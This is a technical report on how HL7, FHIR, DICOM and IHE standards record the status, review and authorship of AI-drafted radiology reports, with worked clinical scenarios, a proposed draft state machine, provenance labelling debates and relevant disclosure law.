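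HL7 (2025) publishes non-binding guidance for mapping OBR-25 to FHIR. R becomes "partial", P becomes "preliminary", F becomes "final" and C becomes "corrected". An AI draft sent as R therefore keeps an accurate status. A trainee's report sent as R under IHE's profile also becomes "partial", so the receiving doctor can't tell from the status that a clinician has already checked it.

Some version 2 codes have no FHIR equivalent in the map. One is M, which marks a correction to a result that is not yet final. The map uses FHIR release 4, which lacks the "modified" status that would be a natural match.

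The standards handle individual findings less well than whole reports. FHIR can store each finding as a separate Observation, which must have its own status. In a working version of its map for OBX-11, HL7 translates P as "preliminary" but gives no equivalent for R. A programmer who has to fill the field could easily choose "preliminary" as the closest match, and an AI draft marked "partial" would then contain findings marked as verified.

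Addenda also lose detail, because they end up labelled as corrections. When a radiologist adds a sentence to a final report, IHE's profile requires the system to resend the whole report with the code C. HL7's map translates C to "corrected" in FHIR, which means that the original had an error, even if the radiologist only answered an extra question. FHIR's "appended" code would be more accurate, but no OBR-25 code maps to it.

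FHIR has no good status code for a draft that a hospital withdraws before anyone signs it, such as one filed in the wrong patient's record. The code "entered-in-error" is for reports withdrawn after a final release, and "cancelled" is for examinations that did not start or finish. HL7 version 2 handles this case better because OBX-11 has the code W for a result posted wrongly, for example to another patient.

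The mismatch with DICOM is an old problem. Koenig (2009), in *Align Document Status Information with DICOM SR*, asked HL7 to clarify how the status of its clinical documents corresponded to DICOM's Preliminary Flag, which was then new. In June 2010, an HL7 working group voted nine to none, with one abstention, that it needed a better way to describe how far an order had progressed. It left the details for later, and the proposal records no agreed mapping between the HL7 statuses and the DICOM flag.

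### How an AI draft becomes "preliminary"

At least one company, AZmed, which sells AI for reading X-rays, recommends the wrong code. Its interface guide, *OBR attributes of the imaging result segment*, sets OBR-25 to P and gives the definition, including the word "verified". IHE's profile excludes P, even though the guide repeats IHE's wording on accession numbers almost exactly. The message may hold a list of findings instead of a full draft report, but either way, software produced the result and presumably sends it before a clinician has checked it.

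This looks more like unfamiliarity than an attempt to mislead. The Radiological Society of North America article *Integrating Imaging Tools Helps Radiology AI Deliver Real Value* quotes a Dr Hutson, who says that many AI companies new to medicine don't know radiology's standards or have little experience with them. P is also easy to choose by mistake, because its short label is "Preliminary", and anyone who reads only the label will think it fits.

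To see what the mistake can do, suppose the emergency patient with suspected pneumonia has started antibiotics and moved to a ward. At 2:10 a.m., the AI server finishes a draft that describes the lungs as clear. It sends the text with P in OBR-25 to the hospital's interface software, which follows HL7's map and converts P to "preliminary".

The hospital has set its EHR to release preliminary reports immediately, because trainees read X-rays overnight and the wards need their opinions. At 2:30, the ward doctor opens the record and sees the heading "Preliminary report" above the text. Knowing that a trainee radiologist is on duty, the doctor assumes the trainee has read the X-ray and stops the antibiotics. At 8:00, a radiologist opens the images, finds a patch of pneumonia behind the heart, corrects the draft and signs the report. The patient has gone five and a half hours without treatment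 because the ward doctor mistook an AI draft for a trainee's report.

The ward doctor's interpretation was reasonable. IHE similarly describes a preliminary report as one that clinicians can use when they need information urgently, with at least one review still to come. The translation was also correct, since P means "preliminary". The only error was in the first message, and no later system could have detected it from the status alone.

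The mistake may also be hard to reconstruct. According to IHE, hospitals typically hide preliminary reports or remove them from the medical record once the final report is out. Someone reviewing the case a month later might find only the radiologist's correct report and wrongly conclude that the ward doctor had ignored it.

The simplest way to avoid this is to keep the draft inside the reporting system until a radiologist signs it. IHE's draft specification covers only reports that are ready for use in patient care, not those still being written. On that view, an unread AI draft does not belong in the EHR. However, IHE does not yet recommend the specification for production use, so it is an uncertain basis for this approach.

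If the hospital sends drafts out, the AI server should send them as R. The interface software would then give them the status "partial", and the hospital could configure the EHR to withhold partial reports from the wards. But a hospital that follows IHE's profile also sends its trainees' reports as R, so the same filter would block the overnight opinions that the wards rely on. To distinguish AI drafts from trainees' reports, the EHR would need information that the status codes do not include, such as a tag identifying AI authorship.

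## The states a draft passes through and the rules for changing them

The status "partial" can keep ward staff from seeing an unfinished report, but it is too coarse for a radiologist choosing which examination to read next. Suppose four chest X-rays on a worklist each have an AI draft coded "partial". Nobody has opened Mr Ahmed's draft. A radiologist is halfway through editing Mrs Brown's. A colleague has rejected Mr Costa's as wrong, and Ms Dunn's went out of date when the radiographer sent another image. The next radiologist should read Mr Ahmed's X-ray, leave Mrs Brown's alone, read Mr Costa's without the draft, and read Ms Dunn's with a new draft or without one.

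IHE's *Integrated Reporting Applications* is a working draft of a profile for programs that radiologists use side by side. It requires the worklist to reflect changes in the FHIR report status. A worklist that showed only this status would give all four patients the same label.

### A fuller set of states

The states in the table below would separate these cases. No standard defines the whole set. It combines the task states and review outcomes in IHE's profiles with the report statuses hospitals already use, and fills the gaps between them.

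The last column is partly based on *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), which proposes recording a source, review status, time and, where relevant, version for each structured element of a report. The paper describes a design from the Dubai company Xylemed and has no clinical results, so it is a reasonable guide to what engineers should store but not evidence that storing it prevents errors.

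| State | Event that enters it | Who or what may trigger it | What the system must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Someone or something asks for a draft | RIS, PACS, radiographer or radiologist | Accession number, list of images, type of analysis, time |
| Running | AI software claims the task | AI software | Software name and version, start time |
| Failed | The task stops, runs too long or produces no usable text | AI software or a monitoring timer | Reason, time, any retry |
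| Ready for review | A complete draft reaches the reporting system | Reporting system, after it checks the identifiers | Original text, version number, images used, arrival time |
| In review | A reader opens the draft with the examination | Radiologist or trainee | Reader's name, opening time, edits so far |
| Accepted, with or without edits | The reader decides to use the draft | Radiologist or trainee | Reader's name, time, text before and after editing |
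| Rejected | The reader decides not to use the draft | Radiologist or trainee | Reader's name, time, reason if given |
| Superseded | The images change, a newer draft replaces this one, or a radiologist signs a report without reviewing it | Software | Cause, time, link to the newer draft or report |
| Signed | A radiologist verifies the report | An authorised radiologist only | Radiologist's name, time, exact text, images present, drafts used |
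| Amended | A radiologist corrects or adds to a signed report | An authorised radiologist only | Earlier text, change, reason, name, time |

"Signed" and "amended" describe the report, while the other states describe a draft. The system has to track the report and the draft separately, because a radiologist may dictate and sign a report while the AI software is still running. It also has to record separately whether anyone has read the examination.

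Accepting a draft and signing the report are separate steps. A radiologist may accept a draft at 10:07, keep working on the report and sign it at 10:12. Closing the report does not accept the draft. If a reader opens a draft and leaves without deciding, the draft should return to "ready for review", with any edits kept.

### From request to finished draft

The existing profiles cover the early states best. IHE's *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020) treats each analysis as a task that moves from scheduled to in progress, and then to complete or cancelled. The system that requests the analysis lists the images to use. AI software claims the task, locking it so no other program can take it. When the software finishes, it records which algorithm ran, what it produced and where the results are stored. A worklist or RIS can subscribe to notices of these changes.

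A cancelled task can include a coded reason, such as missing images, a badly formatted file or an unsupported type of image. The right response depends on the reason. If an image is missing, someone can send it and request another draft, but retrying won't help if the software can't read that type of image.

AIW-I allows software to complete a task successfully without producing any output, so a worklist that showed every completed task as "ready for review" would sometimes send radiologists looking for a draft that doesn't exist. If the software crashes after claiming a task, the task may stay locked and in progress indefinitely. The request can include an expected completion time, which a vendor could use to trigger "failed", but the vendor would have to build that feature.

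Radiologists may not see any of these states. *AI Interest Group for Imaging (AIGI) Task Force*, an undated page on the website of the AI company contextflow, describes radiologists who send images to AI software and get no indication of when the result will reach the PACS. They have to guess whether to wait or start on the next patient. The group suggests adding a status query through AIW-I.

For the format of the output, AIW-I recommends IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), which leaves the steps of reviewing a result to other profiles.

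### From opening to sign-off

Integrated Reporting Applications uses FHIRcast, a standard that lets separate programs share what the user is doing. When a radiologist picks a row, the worklist sends an "open" event through a central hub, and the image viewer and report editor open the same examination. Other events signal new content, a selected item or the closing of the report. If the radiologist reopens an interrupted report, IHE requires the editor to resume where the radiologist stopped.

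The "open" event could trigger "in review", but the "close" event doesn't show what the radiologist decided. It makes the other programs stop displaying the examination, whether the radiologist rejected the draft or stopped to answer the phone, so the vendor has to add the decision.

Synchronisation can also fail without the radiologist knowing. A program that accepts an event and then cannot process it must send an error to the hub, but the profile makes showing that error to the user optional. The report editor could therefore stay on one patient while the viewer moves to another, with no warning unless the vendor has built one.

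IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) defines six review outcomes. A reviewer can accept, modify or reject an AI result, or add one that the software missed. The other two outcomes are "unable to assess" and "unassessed". In one of IHE's examples, software reports three findings, and the reviewer accepts one, corrects one, rejects one and adds a fourth. The reviewing software saves a new file containing the accepted, corrected and added findings. It also saves a record of all four decisions and sends the archive an instruction to hide the original file, which users with special access can still retrieve.

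This works well for a list of findings but poorly for a draft in prose. AIRA covers only DICOM files, so it doesn't apply to text that enters the report through a PowerScribe field. If the software stores its draft as a PDF inside a DICOM file, the whole document counts as one result, which the reviewer can only accept or reject in full.

AIRA is also inconsistent about findings that the reviewer never assessed. In one passage, the new file keeps everything except the results that the reviewer rejected or modified, but in another it also leaves out unassessed results. The inconsistency matters because IHE expects radiologists to skip some findings during ordinary reporting. If a radiologist overlooks a real lung nodule that the software found, one vendor's product might keep it in view while another's hides it, and both vendors could cite the profile in support.

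The maker of the reporting system still defines the step from accepted to signed, because AIRA does not cover the report editor and IHE's diagnostic report specification starts only with finished text. Kämmerer (2025) describes the combined aim as a workflow in which referring doctors receive the signed-off AI results with the signed-off report. But these profiles are trial versions or working drafts, so a hospital has to ask each supplier what it has implemented.

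### Rules that apply in every state

A table of states is of little use if software can move a draft from any state to any other. The five rules below limit those changes. They are also a synthesis, and the profiles enforce only parts of them.

*Only a named, authorised person can make a report final.* DICOM currently requires a human to verify a structured report. IHE, however, allows a machine to assess AI results and anticipates that machines may one day take responsibility for them, once the technology is more mature and the law accepts it. AIW-I also raises the question of how to separate "trusted" algorithms that need no verification from those that do. A hospital that relies on the file format to block machine sign-off could therefore lose that protection in a later version of the standard. Denying software accounts permission to sign is safer. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also place automatic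 finalisation outside the scope of their design.

A draft must not become final automatically, for example after 24 hours without an objection, even if the department has a backlog. The drafts most likely to reach the time limit are those that nobody has opened, so the system would mostly be signing reports that no one had checked. A button that lets a radiologist sign twenty unopened drafts at once has the same problem. The reporting system should prevent radiologists from signing any report they have not opened with its images.

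Automatic signing is easiest to justify for normal X-rays, where the radiologist usually has nothing to add. At the Changi radiologists' median of 12 seconds per film, it would save only about 20 minutes per 100 films. A busy department would notice that saving, but it would lose the only human check on whether the AI was right to call the films normal.

Timers can still remind a radiologist about an old examination, or release a draft that someone left open at the end of a shift. A system could also hold a signed report for five minutes so that the radiologist can recall it, since the timer would only delay a decision that a person has already made.

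*Each draft belongs to a fixed set of images.* The system should store the identifier of every image the model used and compare that list with the examination whenever a new file arrives. AIW-I's requests already list images, and can also list earlier examinations and other documents. The check should count new images of the patient but ignore files that software has derived from them. AI software often saves its results into the same examination, and if those files counted, they would invalidate the draft and might trigger repeated analyses.

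*A rejected draft leaves the examination unread.* Rejection applies only to the software's text, and the patient still needs a report. If rejection closed the task, patients with the worst drafts would be the most likely to go without one. The examination should stay with the radiologist who rejected the draft or go back to the shared list. The next reader should see that a colleague rejected a draft, but should see the text only on request, because a wrong suggestion can still influence someone who knows it is wrong.

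*A new draft never overwrites human text.* It should appear beside the report as a separate version that the radiologist can copy from. This protection has to start when the radiologist opens the draft, before the first edit. A radiologist may read "no fracture", agree and move on without typing. If the software then changed that sentence, the radiologist would sign a statement they had never read. IHE allows report editors to add AI content automatically or on the radiologist's command, so the vendor decides how strictly to follow this rule.

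### A third image at 10:09

A patient falls on an outstretched hand and has two X-rays of the wrist. At 10:04, the AI software writes a draft that reads "No fracture." The radiologist opens it at 10:06 and adds a sentence about arthritis at 10:08. At 10:09, a third X-ray arrives. It is an angled view of the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb, and it shows a fracture that isn't visible in the first two.

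An unsafe system does not record which images the draft was based on, so nothing changes on the reporting screen. The radiologist signs at 10:10 and the worklist removes the examination. The emergency doctor reads a final report of no fracture and sends the patient home without a splint. The third image is in the PACS, but no one has a reason to open it.

A system can also be unsafe if it replaces drafts too readily. Suppose it reruns the model at 10:09 and replaces the text on the screen after the radiologist has read it. The new draft mentions the fracture but omits the sentence about arthritis. The radiologist may sign without noticing either change. The patient would then get the right diagnosis by luck, and the radiologist would have signed a finding they never saw.

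A safe system would handle the same minutes as follows:

- At 10:04, it stores version 1 of the draft with the identifiers of the two images and marks it ready for review.
- At 10:06, it records the radiologist's name and marks the draft in review.
- At 10:09, it finds an image that is not on the list. It marks version 1 superseded, displays a warning and blocks sign-off until the radiologist has opened the new image. The text on the screen does not change.
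- At 10:10, version 2 arrives and appears in a side panel. The radiologist looks at the third image, sees the fracture and corrects the report.
- At 10:12, the radiologist signs. The system stores the final text, the three images and both versions of the draft.

The profiles cover part of this case. Under an option in AIW-I, the PACS can notify the requesting system when images become available, but IHE leaves the response to that system's own logic. The notice does not itself withdraw version 1. AIRA ties an assessment to the files that existed when the assessment began, so if the radiologist had accepted the draft at 10:07, the acceptance would apply only to version 1. The AI software could use FHIRcast to announce version 2 to the report editor by publishing it in the reporting session. If the software only stores version 2 in the PACS, the other programs may not detect it.

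A hospital could avoid many late images by waiting until the radiographer marks the examination complete, as Northwestern's system apparently did. The delay matters little for a routine wrist X-ray, but it could hold up a warning about a collapsed lung. Waiting also does not help when a radiographer adds an image after completing the examination, so the system still needs to compare the lists.

If the third image had arrived at 10:15, after sign-off, nobody would have had a reason to open the draft again, so a warning on it would have been useless. The examination would need to return to the worklist with a note that it contains an unread image. The radiologist could then correct the report in an addendum, which would change its state to "amended", and phone the emergency doctor.

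### Two AI products and one examination

A hospital may buy one product that drafts whole chest X-ray reports and another that specialises in fractures. AIW-I's lock stops two programs from claiming the same task, but it does not help if the hospital has created a separate task for each product. Both products can then finish properly and produce conflicting drafts. AIRA allows several assessments to run in parallel, but IHE does not specify what to do when they conflict.

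When two products draft a report for the same study, the system should give each draft its own state, version number and image list. One product, chosen in advance, can fill the report editor, while the other's text appears beside it. Without that choice, the radiologist's starting text depends on which server was faster that day. If one draft reports a rib fracture and the other describes the ribs as normal, the radiologist needs to see the disagreement, which may be the most useful information the two products provide.

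A vendor might prefer to have software merge the drafts. The merged text is then a new draft, with its own version number and links to both originals. It should still show the disagreement about the rib. A language model asked to write one fluent report could easily remove that disagreement by dropping one statement or replacing both with something vague.

When the radiologist signs, an unused draft should become "rejected" if the radiologist read it and disagreed. If the radiologist never looked at it, it should become "superseded", with "not reviewed" as the cause. If unread drafts were labeled "rejected", the hospital would count them as mistakes by the software, and the product that always appeared in the side panel would seem worse than it was.

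### A trainee who edits the draft first

For example, a trainee might correct two sentences in an AI draft report on a chest X-ray and issue it as a preliminary report. The draft is now "accepted with edits", but the report is still unsigned because the hospital requires a consultant (a senior radiologist) to verify it. The examination should move from the trainee's worklist to the consultant's. If it is labelled only "accepted", it might disappear from both lists.

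The trainee and the consultant need separate entries because the trainee decided that the AI's text was usable after correction, while the consultant decides whether the trainee's report is right. AIRA can represent successive reviews, but the latest reviewer replaces the earlier one as the person responsible, and the archive hides the earlier assessment record from ordinary view. That is reasonable for showing who is responsible now, but the reporting system has to show the original draft and the trainee's version side by side for a consultant who wants to know what the trainee changed.

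The trainee may also be called away before finishing, leaving a draft with both checked and unchecked sentences. The requirement to resume an interrupted report could then bring up this partly checked draft when the consultant opens the report. The system should show that the trainee had not finished and let the consultant return to the original AI draft or start from an empty report. If the trainee had instead rejected the draft and dictated a new report, a later run of the AI software should not change that report. The consultant could open the new AI draft for comparison, but the text awaiting signature would still be the trainee's.

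## Recording who wrote and who checked the text

Once the consultant signs the trainee's corrected report, the EHR may show only the consultant's name. A single name doesn't show separately who generated the words, who edited them, who verified them, and who is responsible for them. It is enough when a radiologist dictates a whole report, because one person fills all four roles. Here, the software generated most of the words, the trainee edited them, both doctors verified them, and the consultant is responsible for them.

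An engineer looking for the cause of a false finding needs to know which words the software generated. A training supervisor wants to see what the trainee changed. A patient with a complaint mostly needs to know who is responsible for the report.

HL7's *Provenance participant type* already has separate codes for these roles: an author originates the content, an editor alters it, a verifier checks that it is correct and appropriate, and a legal authenticator accepts legal responsibility for it. The codes don't fit AI drafts perfectly, because the definition of "author" also includes responsibility for the information, which software can't take.

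### The AIAST label and the Provenance record

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking health data that AI has produced or changed. It offers a short label and a longer record.

The label is the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). It goes in the header that every FHIR resource (a unit of data such as a DiagnosticReport) has, so software can look for it without knowing what kind of data the resource holds. A sender can also label a single element inside a resource. In one of the guide's examples, HL7 labels the conclusion of a DiagnosticReport and the code that goes with it.

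The AIAST label alone does not show whether anyone reviewed the text or how much of it the AI wrote. It does help with the overnight problem, in which the status "partial" could mean either an unread AI draft or a trainee's report. A hospital could release partial reports without the label and withhold those with it. But if the trainee had corrected an AI draft, the report would be partial and labelled, just like a draft nobody had opened. The hospital would then withhold it, and the ward would again lose the overnight opinion.

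To separate those two cases, the EHR needs the longer record, which FHIR calls Provenance. It is a separate resource that points to the report, or to one element of it. For an AI-drafted chest X-ray report, it could hold:

- the time at which the AI produced the text
- the software's manufacturer, name and version
- the inputs, such as the earlier report, the reason for the examination and the prompt (the instructions the model received)
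- a model card, which is a document describing the model and its training data
- the people involved and their roles, such as a named radiologist as verifier.

HL7 gives a full example in which an AI system is the author and a human is the verifier, even though its definition of "author" includes responsibility.

However, the guide makes Provenance optional. If a supplier does create the record, the ballot version of the format, HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, requires it to name at least one AI device but no human. A supplier could therefore comply without ever recording a review. If a record names no verifier, nobody can tell whether the review didn't happen or the software didn't store it. HL7 noted that AIAST leaves out clinician review and experimented with extra label codes, but has since removed them. A hospital that wants evidence of review therefore has to require a verifier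 entry in its own contract.

### Which version of the guide applies

The guide's pages are inconsistent on whether the label is mandatory, because HL7 changed the rule during 2026. The ballot version let implementers choose between labels and Provenance. A later HL7 working text strongly recommended using both but did not require labels, on the grounds that they could have adverse effects in some uses. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), notes from an August meeting, reports that John Moehrke, co-chair of HL7's security working group, had come to favour a compulsory label. He argued that without one, receiving software has to search for a Provenance record every time. The working version now requires the AIAST label on every resource that AI has influenced, even if the AI influenced only one element.

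By November 2026, that version was numbered 1.0.0 and marked as a first standard for trial use. But HL7 describes it as an unauthorised build that changes regularly, and its overview still had a placeholder in place of a plain-language summary. A supplier that promises to follow the guide should name the version, since software that writes only Provenance records could comply with the August text but not the November text.

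The guide also relies on the sending system to label AI involvement and provides no way to detect it. When radiologists paste a draft from a separate computer, as in the Chinese trial, the reporting system has no record of where the text came from. The guide doesn't yet cover HL7 version 2 messages, so a label could be lost when a hospital sends the report to its EHR in that format.

HL7 also gives no rule for recording a chain of AI programs, such as one that produces a list of findings and another that turns the list into sentences. The engineer Malte Sussdorff said at the August meeting that his team saves the output of each step with its own Provenance record. His software turns doctors' speech into structured data, which a doctor approves before the system saves it. According to Health Samurai, the software was running in two German practices with about ten doctors, and he was building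 an "AI assisted" marker that opens the full record when a doctor clicks it. This small, self-reported example from outside radiology shows that an ordinary practice can store these records, but it does not show that anyone has caught an error with them.

### Devices and people in DICOM

DICOM structured reports name the author in the Author Observer field and the person who verifies the content in the Verifying Observer field. The author may be a device. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026) gives the example of a document that a computer-aided detection device authors, a technologist attests, and a physician verifies. The attestor's role also suits a trainee who checks a draft before the consultant signs it. An attestor can't also be the Verifying Observer, though an author may verify their own work.

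DICOM lists no role for an editor, so a radiologist who rewrites half of an AI draft would probably appear as a second author. DICOM also assigns verifying the report and taking responsibility for its content to a single role, the Verifying Observer.

The author field is optional, so a file can leave out the software. If the file names a device, DICOM requires the manufacturer, the model name and a unique identifier, but not the software version. Not requiring the version is a poor choice for AI, because a retrained model can behave quite differently under the same product name, as SimonMed's did.

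A structured report can also record authors for individual items within the document. The items are arranged in a tree, and DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024) explains that each item inherits its author from the item above unless the file sets a new one. The document could name the AI as its default author and the radiologist as the author of one added finding. DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024) describes a similar method for findings copied from another structured report, which keep a record of their source document.

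If a new document includes content from an earlier one, even in modified form, DICOM requires a reference to the earlier document. The reference can include a digital signature or a checksum, which reveals whether someone has since altered the earlier file. This would connect a signed report to its AI draft well, but only if both were structured reports. Most signed radiology reports are not, and a draft inserted through a template field leaves no file to refer to.

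### One report, sentence by sentence

Suppose AI software drafts three sentences about a chest X-ray. The radiologist keeps one, edits one, deletes one and dictates a new one.

| Action | AI draft | Signed report | What a sentence-level record can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | "The heart is normal in size." | "The heart is normal in size." | Software as author, radiologist as verifier |
| Edited | "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe." | "Shadowing in the right lower lobe, possibly pneumonia." | Software as author, radiologist as editor and verifier |
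| Dictated | None | "The feeding tube ends in the stomach." | Radiologist as author and verifier |
| Deleted | "6 mm nodule in the left upper lobe." | None | **Nothing, unless the system keeps the draft** |

A record for the whole report would contain the AIAST label and, if the supplier had included Provenance, the software version and the radiologist's name. It would show that AI contributed something and that the radiologist verified the result. An engineer using the record to study the model's errors could easily blame the model for a mistake the radiologist made when dictating the sentence about the feeding tube.

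A more detailed record separates the three surviving sentences, but this is awkward in FHIR because its elements are usually larger than a sentence. A DiagnosticReport's conclusion is one block of text, so a label on it covers every sentence in it. The reporting system could store each finding as its own Observation, or record the position of each AI-written passage in the text. At the August meeting, Sam Schifman of Red Hat advised keeping references to exact passages in the Provenance record, so that programs reading the report don't all have to process them.

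Recording who wrote a sentence is also easier than recording the evidence for it. Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose linking statements to measurements and marked areas of the image, but they accept that a normal finding may have nothing specific to link to. Someone can check the location of a nodule, but the record for "the heart is normal in size" may contain little more than the name of the radiologist who agreed.

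The deleted sentence is the hardest to preserve, because the signed report has no text left to label. The radiologist may have taken the nodule for a blood vessel seen end-on, and may have been right. But if a CT scan eight months later finds a cancer in the same place, an investigator needs the deleted sentence to see that the software reported the nodule and the radiologist removed it. Without that sentence, the investigator would probably conclude that both had missed the nodule, and might recommend buying detection software that the hospital already had.

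The remedy is to keep the original draft as a separate, unchangeable version and link the signed report to it. A Provenance record can identify the report as a revision of that draft. The link must point to the exact version, because a link to "the current draft" could later lead to different text. A hospital can then compare the two texts, much as Northwestern's log allowed, and recover all four actions with fair accuracy. The comparison still can't distinguish a sentence the radiologist kept from one they deleted and then dictated in the same words. It also can't show whether the radiologist thought about a sentence before keeping it.

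Radiologists have a reasonable objection to storing deleted lines. After a cancer diagnosis, a correct suggestion that the radiologist rejected looks damning, even if they had rightly rejected fifty similar ones that month. Investigators should therefore see the radiologist's other deletions too. The deleted text also shouldn't appear in the ordinary report, where a treating doctor might act on a finding that the radiologist had ruled out. A restricted archive would address both concerns better than erasing the draft.

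### Whether the label should survive sign-off

Nobody seriously disputes that an unread draft should have an AI label. After sign-off there is a real disagreement, and the best argument for keeping the label concerns tracing errors:

1. Some software faults come to light only after radiologists have signed the affected reports.
2. The hospital must then find those reports and check them again.
3. It can find them only if a stored record still connects each report to the software.

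The first two premises are hard to deny. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a blog post by a member of HL7's security working group, likewise argues that transparency records let people find and re-examine data after a model or prompt proves unsafe. The third premise supports keeping a record, but an AIAST label alone would be a weak record. Cognita's models were drafting more than 37,000 examinations a day in October 2026, so a fault that lasted two weeks could affect about 518,000 examinations. A search by software version and date could find those examinations. A search for AIAST alone could return nearly 8 million, plus every report that involved another AI product.

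A server log could serve the same purpose without any label in the report, at least inside one hospital. But the log isn't sent with the patient to other hospitals. If another hospital relies on the report, its staff can learn of the fault only from information attached to the report.

Audit is a similar reason to label reports. A department that wants to know whether AI drafts change its error rate must know which reports started from one. It must also know which drafts radiologists rejected, and the signed reports in those cases may rightly have no label, so the log is better for audit than the label.

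The third argument is that labels would let developers exclude reports with AI-written sentences when they train new drafting models. Otherwise, those reports could pass one model's mistakes and habits of phrasing to the next. This risk is plausible, but its size depends on how many mistakes survive the radiologist's review. Excluding every labelled report would also discard some of the best training material, the sentences that radiologists corrected. Sentence-level records would be much more useful, because developers could train on corrections such as "possibly pneumonia" and skip the AI-written sentences that radiologists left unchanged.

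HL7 also has a code, MLTRAINING, for requests to use data to train a model. *Controlling AI in Healthcare* (2025), another post by the same working group member, explains that a hospital can refuse such requests for a whole dataset or for patients who object. These controls govern permission, so developers would still need a separate record of which text came from AI.

The main argument against keeping the label is that the radiologist has adopted the text. It runs as follows:

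1. By signing, the radiologist takes responsibility for every sentence.
2. Once someone has taken responsibility for a sentence, its origin no longer matters.
3. So the label has no further use.

The first premise is right, and it is the reason for sign-off. The second confuses who is responsible for the words with who generated them. For dictated reports, DICOM already provides separate places for the dictating physician, the typist or speech recognition software, and the physician who signs. Recording the speech software is not generally seen as weakening the signature, and the record helps to explain why a report says "hypertension" when the radiologist said "hypotension".

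The objection is stronger if it concerns what a treating doctor sees. A ward doctor deciding on antibiotics needs to know that a radiologist has verified the report, and may give it too little weight if a prominent label suggests that it is still an AI draft. That is a good reason to keep the label out of the headline, but it doesn't justify deleting the stored record.

The other objection is that a label on nearly every report does not help readers tell reports apart. The strength of this objection depends on how widely a hospital applies the label. The guide defines AI broadly enough to include many ordinary algorithms. It leaves out HL7's separate code for dictation, although speech recognition often uses AI too. If hospitals labelled every report in which software had tidied a sentence, nearly every report would soon carry AIAST, and readers would learn to ignore it.

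But the details would become more useful if every report carried the label. If 95% of reports involved AI, the software version would still distinguish the faulty ones from the rest, and sentence-level records would still distinguish the sentence about the nodule from the one about the feeding tube. The objection holds against the bare label but not against the Provenance record, yet HL7 has made the label mandatory and the record optional. For signed radiology reports, it would make more sense to require the record and make the label optional.

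### Disclosure and logging law

Laws on AI-generated text in healthcare mostly concern what patients must be told, and some exempt text that a clinician has reviewed. None of the laws below requires a signed report to show which sentences came from AI.

The EU AI Act's transparency article requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. This duty would not normally apply to a report in a patient's record, because the report is not published to inform the public. The same article requires suppliers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, except where the software only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's input substantially unchanged. Writing a report from images goes well beyond editing,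 so a supplier would probably have to mark the draft. The Act does not clearly require the hospital to preserve that mark after a radiologist has edited and signed the text. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The Act's logging rules are more demanding. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as with Class IIb software such as a2z-Drafter. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were postponed and apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Six months would be too short for the nodule that led to a diagnosis eight months later, so a hospital should keep its logs for longer than the legal minimum.

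In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to have ways of recording and examining activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It doesn't specifically require them to record whether AI wrote a report, so a log showing only that a radiologist opened and signed the report could satisfy it.

Texas has no exemption for reviewed text. Since 1 September 2025, SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and to tell their patients that they use it. Since 1 January 2026, HB 149 has also required disclosure of AI used in healthcare services, normally by the date of the service, with more time in an emergency. A general notice to the patient may be enough, without any mark on the report.

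Since 1 January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required healthcare providers to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human in clinical messages to patients that they generate with generative AI. The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed. This exemption should cover a properly signed radiology report that a patient opens online, but an AI draft that reached the patient before anyone had read it would need the disclaimer. A hospital that relies on the exemption should be able to show that someone read the text, which AIAST does not record.

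## Showing provisional and final status to radiologists and treating clinicians

Most doctors never open the fields that store status codes and authorship records. They see only what is on the screen, and a radiologist needs different information from it than a ward doctor does. The radiologist will read the images anyway, and wants to know whether a draft exists, how old it is, which software wrote it and whether it covers every image. The ward doctor may act on the text within minutes and needs to know whether a qualified person has verified it.

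### What the radiologist sees

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says doctors should know when an AI product has run and produced a result. It also encourages manufacturers to show whether the software is still processing, has finished, or has rejected the images and why. The college is the main professional body for US radiologists, and its council approved the guidance in 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*.

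One worklist column can show most of this. For a wrist examination with three X-rays, the cell might read "AI draft 10:04, 2 of 3 images". Other rows might read "AI draft running", "No AI draft: image type not supported" or "No AI draft expected". The cell should never be blank, because a blank is as ambiguous as an empty template field. A clock time is safer than "5 minutes old", which becomes wrong if the worklist stops refreshing. The column should be separate from the one that shows whether anyone has read the examination.

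The product's name and version need not appear until the radiologist opens the report. Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose that drafted text should also show its source, such as the scanner's settings, a measurement, an earlier report or a model's output, and that the software should flag unsupported claims. Showing the source would help because sentences need different checks. A radiologist can compare a sentence about scanning technique with the scanner's data, but has to look at the bones to check "no fracture". A marker on every sentence would clutter the screen, so the editor could show sources on request and always display the warnings.

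### What the treating clinician sees

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, calls for radiologists to label preliminary reports as distinct from final ones, but it doesn't prescribe the wording. It reserves interpretation for physicians, including those in training, so technologists and other staff should not interpret images, even in a draft that only the radiologist sees. This rule shows that the college regards a preliminary report as a doctor's work, so an AI draft should not be labeled preliminary. The rule is about people, however, and applying it to software would ban AI drafts altogether, which the college clearly doesn't intend.

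"Draft" alone is also unclear, because a ward doctor may think it means a colleague's unfinished report. "AI-generated" has the same weakness as the AIAST label, because it could also describe a signed report. The table gives one set of wordings that avoids these problems. The first column matters outside radiology only if the hospital shows AI drafts there.

| Place | Unread AI draft | Trainee's preliminary report | Final report |
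|---|---|---|---|
| First line of the report and of the impression | "AI DRAFT, 02:10. No doctor has checked this text against the images." | "PRELIMINARY, 02:25. Read by Dr Shah, trainee. Consultant review to follow." | "FINAL, 08:12. Verified by Dr Osei, consultant radiologist." |
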